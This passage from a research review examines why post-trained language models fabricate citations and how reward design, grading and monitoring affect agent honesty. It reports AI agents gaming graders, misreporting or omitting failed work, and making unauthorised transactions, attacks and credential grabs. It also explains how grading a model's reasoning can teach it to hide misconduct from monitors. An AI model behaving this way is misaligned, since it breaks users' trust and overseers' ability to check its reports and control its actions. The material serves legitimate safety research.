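- **Obscure-but-real:** the source exists, but other works have cited it only 2 to 49 times, so the model has probably not memorised it.
- **Unanswerable:** no such source exists, so any citation the model offers is fabricated.

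Naboulsi registered the questions, predictions and statistical tests before collecting any answers. Pre-registration makes it harder to pick a hypothesis that happens to fit the data afterwards.

The main analysis used twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from three open model families (two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2). Each family supplied a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and three post-trained versions: one saved after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, one saved after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the final release. Naboulsi later added another base model and two post-trained ones.

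Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One asked only the question. Another also asked for at least two academic citations. A third said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and a fourth asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The twelve checkpoints produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations.

An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and an answer without citations counted as honest. Software looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a judge model with web access reviewed any the software couldn't confirm. The judge could also mark a real source as failing to support the claim but never did, so the results show only whether the cited sources exist.

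### What happens when the prompt asks for citations

The table gives the estimated percentage of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Checkpoints | Plain question | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 9.0 | 0.8 | −8.3 |
| Nine post-trained models | 34.2 | 73.7 | +39.5 |
| Four base models | 11.9 | 10.1 | −1.8 |
| Eleven post-trained models | 35.2 | 74.9 | +39.8 |

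Asking for citations therefore raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. The difference was 41.5 points (before rounding) with all fifteen checkpoints, and it appeared in all three fields. Because the prompt changed while each model stayed the same, differences between models can't explain the rise among the post-trained ones.

The low figures for the base models aren't evidence of care, because the three original ones included a citation in only 5% to 21% of their answers across all prompts and mostly stopped citing when asked for sources. The base model added later, Qwen2.5-72B, cited heavily, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi doesn't know why it behaved like a post-trained model.

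Part of the increase among post-trained models arises because the study counts answers that contain at least one fabricated citation. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being fabricated, an answer with two citations has a 64% chance of containing a fabrication. Models cited more when asked to, so this measure would have risen even if each citation was as reliable as before. Holding the number of citations fixed makes the effect much smaller but doesn't remove it.

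A longer answer also has more room for citations, but length explains only part of the rise. Fabrications appeared in 45.5% of the post-trained models' answers when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, compared with 73.8% when the prompt asked for citations.

The judge model's errors make the absolute percentages uncertain. Naboulsi checked 20 citations that the databases had supposedly confirmed and found that eight were fabricated. The judge then re-examined 6,852 such citations, and the figures above include its corrections. Without them, the difference falls from 47.8 points to 33.5. On a sample of 150 citations, the full procedure caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of its fabrication verdicts were right. Naboulsi labelled that sample alone, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed.

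Partway through the study, the judge also became more likely to call citations fabricated. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift differed between stages of training. The tests for a difference between prompts were less clear. Only one found a difference, and it came from the prompt that encouraged uncertainty, which isn't part of the main comparison. The differences between groups are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

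### A large rise and a failed prediction

Fabrication also rose with training when Naboulsi averaged over the prompts. On obscure but real questions, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final releases. With fifteen checkpoints, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest on these questions. If training rewards answers that look well sourced, a model gains most from inventing a citation when it can't recall a real one, because on known-real questions it can earn the same reward by citing a real source.

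The data didn't support this prediction. The odds of fabrication grew 9% faster per training stage on obscure questions than on known ones in the analysis of twelve checkpoints, and 7% more slowly in the analysis of fifteen. Both differences could be due to chance. The first analysis had only a 73% probability of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so its null result meant little. The second had an 83% probability at the usual significance threshold, but only 69% at the stricter threshold that Naboulsi's correction for multiple tests could require. Its null result is moderately good evidence that the rise isn't concentrated on obscure questions.

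Fabrication rose more slowly on unanswerable questions than on known-real ones. It may have had less room to rise because it started higher, but the study doesn't test this.

The timing of the rise is harder to reconcile with reward hacking. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times as high both after training on preferences and in the final releases. In these families, most of the increase therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates example answers and receives no reward, and not during the later stages, which optimise for preferred or higher-scoring answers. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly, for instance if models trained with rewards wrote some of the examples.

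### A preference model that favoured more citations

Naboulsi built a simple preference model to test whether a careless evaluator would favour the post-trained models. The preference model uses four features of an answer: the number of citations, whether their format looks right, how plausible the authors look, and how plausible the venues look. It does not check whether the sources exist.

The preference model was trained on 14,400 Tülu answers, half of them from post-trained checkpoints. Naboulsi tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, each pairing the base model with the final release. It preferred the final release's answer in 86% of pairs, but in only 52%, barely above chance, when both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards the number of citations and that their appearance has almost no additional effect.

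The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because 856 of the 904 pairs with equal counts were ties. The ties probably arose because neither answer cited anything. In the other 48 pairs, the preference model chose the final release 38 times. Appearance may therefore matter too, but 48 pairs are too few to show how much.

This test shows that a reward could favour fabrication if it counts citations without checking them. The preference model is Naboulsi's own, and none of these experiments examined the rewards that trained Tülu or OLMo, so they don't show that the developers used such a reward.

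### Why the answer is "possibly, but not proven"

Naboulsi's answer to whether reward hacking causes post-trained models to fabricate is "possibly, but not proven". Consistent with reward hacking, the models fabricate more when the prompt asks for sources, and an evaluator that counted citations would prefer their answers. But reward hacking should also concentrate fabrication on obscure questions, which Naboulsi did not find, and the models may simply be following instructions.

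Post-training teaches models to do what users ask. If a user asks for two citations and the model can't recall any, it can comply only by inventing them. A model could learn to do this from examples of helpful answers, without any reward for citations. A base model has learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, so it doesn't have the same tendency to comply. The prompt that asked for long answers rules out length as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following.

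The prompt that encouraged admitting uncertainty reduced the share of answers with any citation to 31.9%, from 67.7% with the plain question. This fits the same explanation, since models may just be following instructions when they cite more after a request for citations and less after a request for caution.

Naboulsi says that separating the two explanations requires changing the reward during training. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one rewarded for any citation and one rewarded only for citations to real sources, then give both the same prompts. Some of the training experiments on citation rewards changed the reward, but none measured how the resulting models respond to different requests for sources.

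### When training rewards cheating

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic changed what training rewarded, though not for citations. According to Naboulsi, they ran reinforcement learning on 80 environments they had identified as vulnerable to reward hacking. The model then behaved badly in situations far from those it had trained on. Its reasoning often considered how a grader would score it, and one form of this, grader sycophancy, appeared in 27% of episodes. Yet on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit and many of its standard alignment tests, the model looked as well aligned as before this training.

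An earlier Anthropic study also found that learning to cheat can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when researchers asked for help writing code for the safety study itself, a model that had learned to hack its rewards produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when programming.

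These results make loopholes in multi-term rewards more worrying. An agent that learns to collect a bonus for perfunctory searches might also learn a more general habit of doing whatever scores well. The Anthropic experiments deliberately used exploitable training, so they don't show how often a minor loophole in an otherwise sensible reward has this effect. But they show that a model can pass ordinary alignment tests after learning to hack rewards, so good test results in a developer's own report don't rule out that the model learned to do so.

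### What OpenAI says it rewards and penalises

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained and tested the model it released in September 2026. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise in tasks. The company also trains the model to take care with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which sets out when to pause and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In its shorter *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says its alignment improvements extend from the data used in pre-training to "our grading during reinforcement learning".

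These statements describe what the training discourages but give no weights, formulas or ablations, so we can't tell whether an unauthorised action subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, cancels the reward or breaches a separate constraint.

The published tests placed agents in simulated workplaces with tools such as email, browsers and sales software. The agents faced ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. The table gives percentages for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the confirmation policy in the prompt.

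| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without a written policy in the prompt, Astra behaved much better than Sol. But adding one to Sol's prompt reduced its unauthorised transactions almost to Astra's level, without further training. A designer who can state the rules clearly should probably try putting them in the prompt before adding another penalty to the reward.

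Another test gave agents very difficult hacking exercises whose answers they could also obtain by attacking a piece of infrastructure outside their assigned target. Sol mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to match this test, so the result could mean that penalties from other tasks carried over. However, OpenAI also changed the pre-training data and taught Astra to reason through examples of its behavioural rules, and the test can't separate the effects of these changes.

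OpenAI reports two tests of honesty about failed work. In the first, the task would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In the second, which uses coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra, such as claiming to have checked something it hadn't. Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. These results describe how the models behave, but not how the reward scores an unsupported claim or an admission of failure.

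Tests by outside organisations are less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. On a subset of attempts likely to provoke such behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of its task in its reasoning but often went beyond them.

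Astra often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Sha and colleagues rewarded a similar habit of asking. The institute's result shows that asking for approval is of little use if the agent then acts without getting it. Astra also often considered that the situation might be simulated, so the institute can't say how often Astra would do the same with real systems.

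OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without permission, Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials.

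### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the scope of its tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or how it reports its work.

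Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", meaning that it stopped less often before a task was complete. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

This resembles the exchange-rate problem in a summed reward, where a larger reward for completing tasks can make shortcuts worthwhile despite the penalty. But a change in the training tasks or the model's capabilities could produce the same pattern, and OpenAI said it still planned to investigate the cause. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's safety head did not name in the reporting. The decision to scrap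 the launch shows that honesty and staying within scope can get worse from one version to the next, but it doesn't show whether any particular reward term works.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

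The terms for unsupported claims described so far can't easily penalise an omission like this. Suppose an agent searches for five figures, finds four and reports them correctly without mentioning the fifth. Every claim has support and every citation is real, so the report passes both checks. To catch the omission, the scorer has to compare the report with a record of what the agent tried or a list of what the task required. A rubric could include a criterion for disclosing failed steps, but the trainer would need to know which steps had failed.

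### Whether to grade the reasoning

Several of the training methods above score what the model writes in its reasoning. AWPO adds a judge's score for the quality of the reasoning, Proof-of-Use rewards the agent for declaring which passages it relies on, and RLSeek penalises steps without accurate quotations. Rewards for citing evidence in the reasoning are meant to ensure that the evidence affects the answer and isn't just listed at the end.

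OpenAI has a reason to avoid such scores. It uses the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before and between actions, to detect misbehaviour. It says a core goal of its research is to keep this reasoning useful for monitoring. In the system card, OpenAI says it is fairly confident that there were "no significant direct CoT grading pressures" on Astra.

Grading an agent's reasoning can teach it to hide misconduct. Suppose an agent can gain 0.2 by citing a page it never opened, but a grader subtracts 0.5 if its reasoning admits that it didn't open the page. The agent gets −0.3 if it cites the page and admits this, 0 if it doesn't cite the page, and 0.2 if it cites the page without admitting it. Training then favours the last option, so the false citation remains and a monitor that reads the reasoning loses its best evidence of it.

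Avoiding direct grading doesn't fully protect the reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra could more easily control what it wrote there. This control increased during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI is still investigating. Rewards for the final result also affect the reasoning indirectly, because methods such as GRPO reinforce the reasoning in a successful rollout along with the answer.

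This also makes OpenAI's comparison on Codex tasks harder to interpret, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour partly by reading the models' chains of thought. If Astra's chains of thought reveal less than Sol's, some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could come from weaker detection rather than better behaviour. The tests that directly check for an unauthorised purchase or an attack on the wrong system don't have this weakness.

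Supporters of rewards for citations in the reasoning can reply that a short declaration in a fixed format differs from free reasoning. Proof-of-Use doesn't penalise the agent for admitting a bad intention, so the agent has less incentive to hide one. A small research agent may also need this kind of monitoring less than a model with access to a company's systems. But the reward still teaches the agent what its reasoning should look like, and the agent may learn to write convincing declarations that have little to do with how it reaches its answer.

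A practical compromise would be for the agent to name the passages it relies on outside its private reasoning, in a separate field or in the answer itself, and for the reward to score only that text. DR Tulu's citation term, for instance, scores the final report. The checks for existence and support would work as before, and the agent could still write in its private reasoning that a source looked weak without a grader penalising it. The reward would still put indirect pressure on the rest of the reasoning, and the designer could no longer correct a bad step directly.

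OpenAI is also looking at monitors that use a model's internal activations instead of its words. In a small test of this idea in Naboulsi's study, a simple classifier trained on the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model distinguished fabricated citations from real ones with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. The first result suggests that a program could flag some doubtful citations without reading the model's reasoning. But it comes from one small model, and nobody has shown that the classifier would still work if training used its score as a reward.
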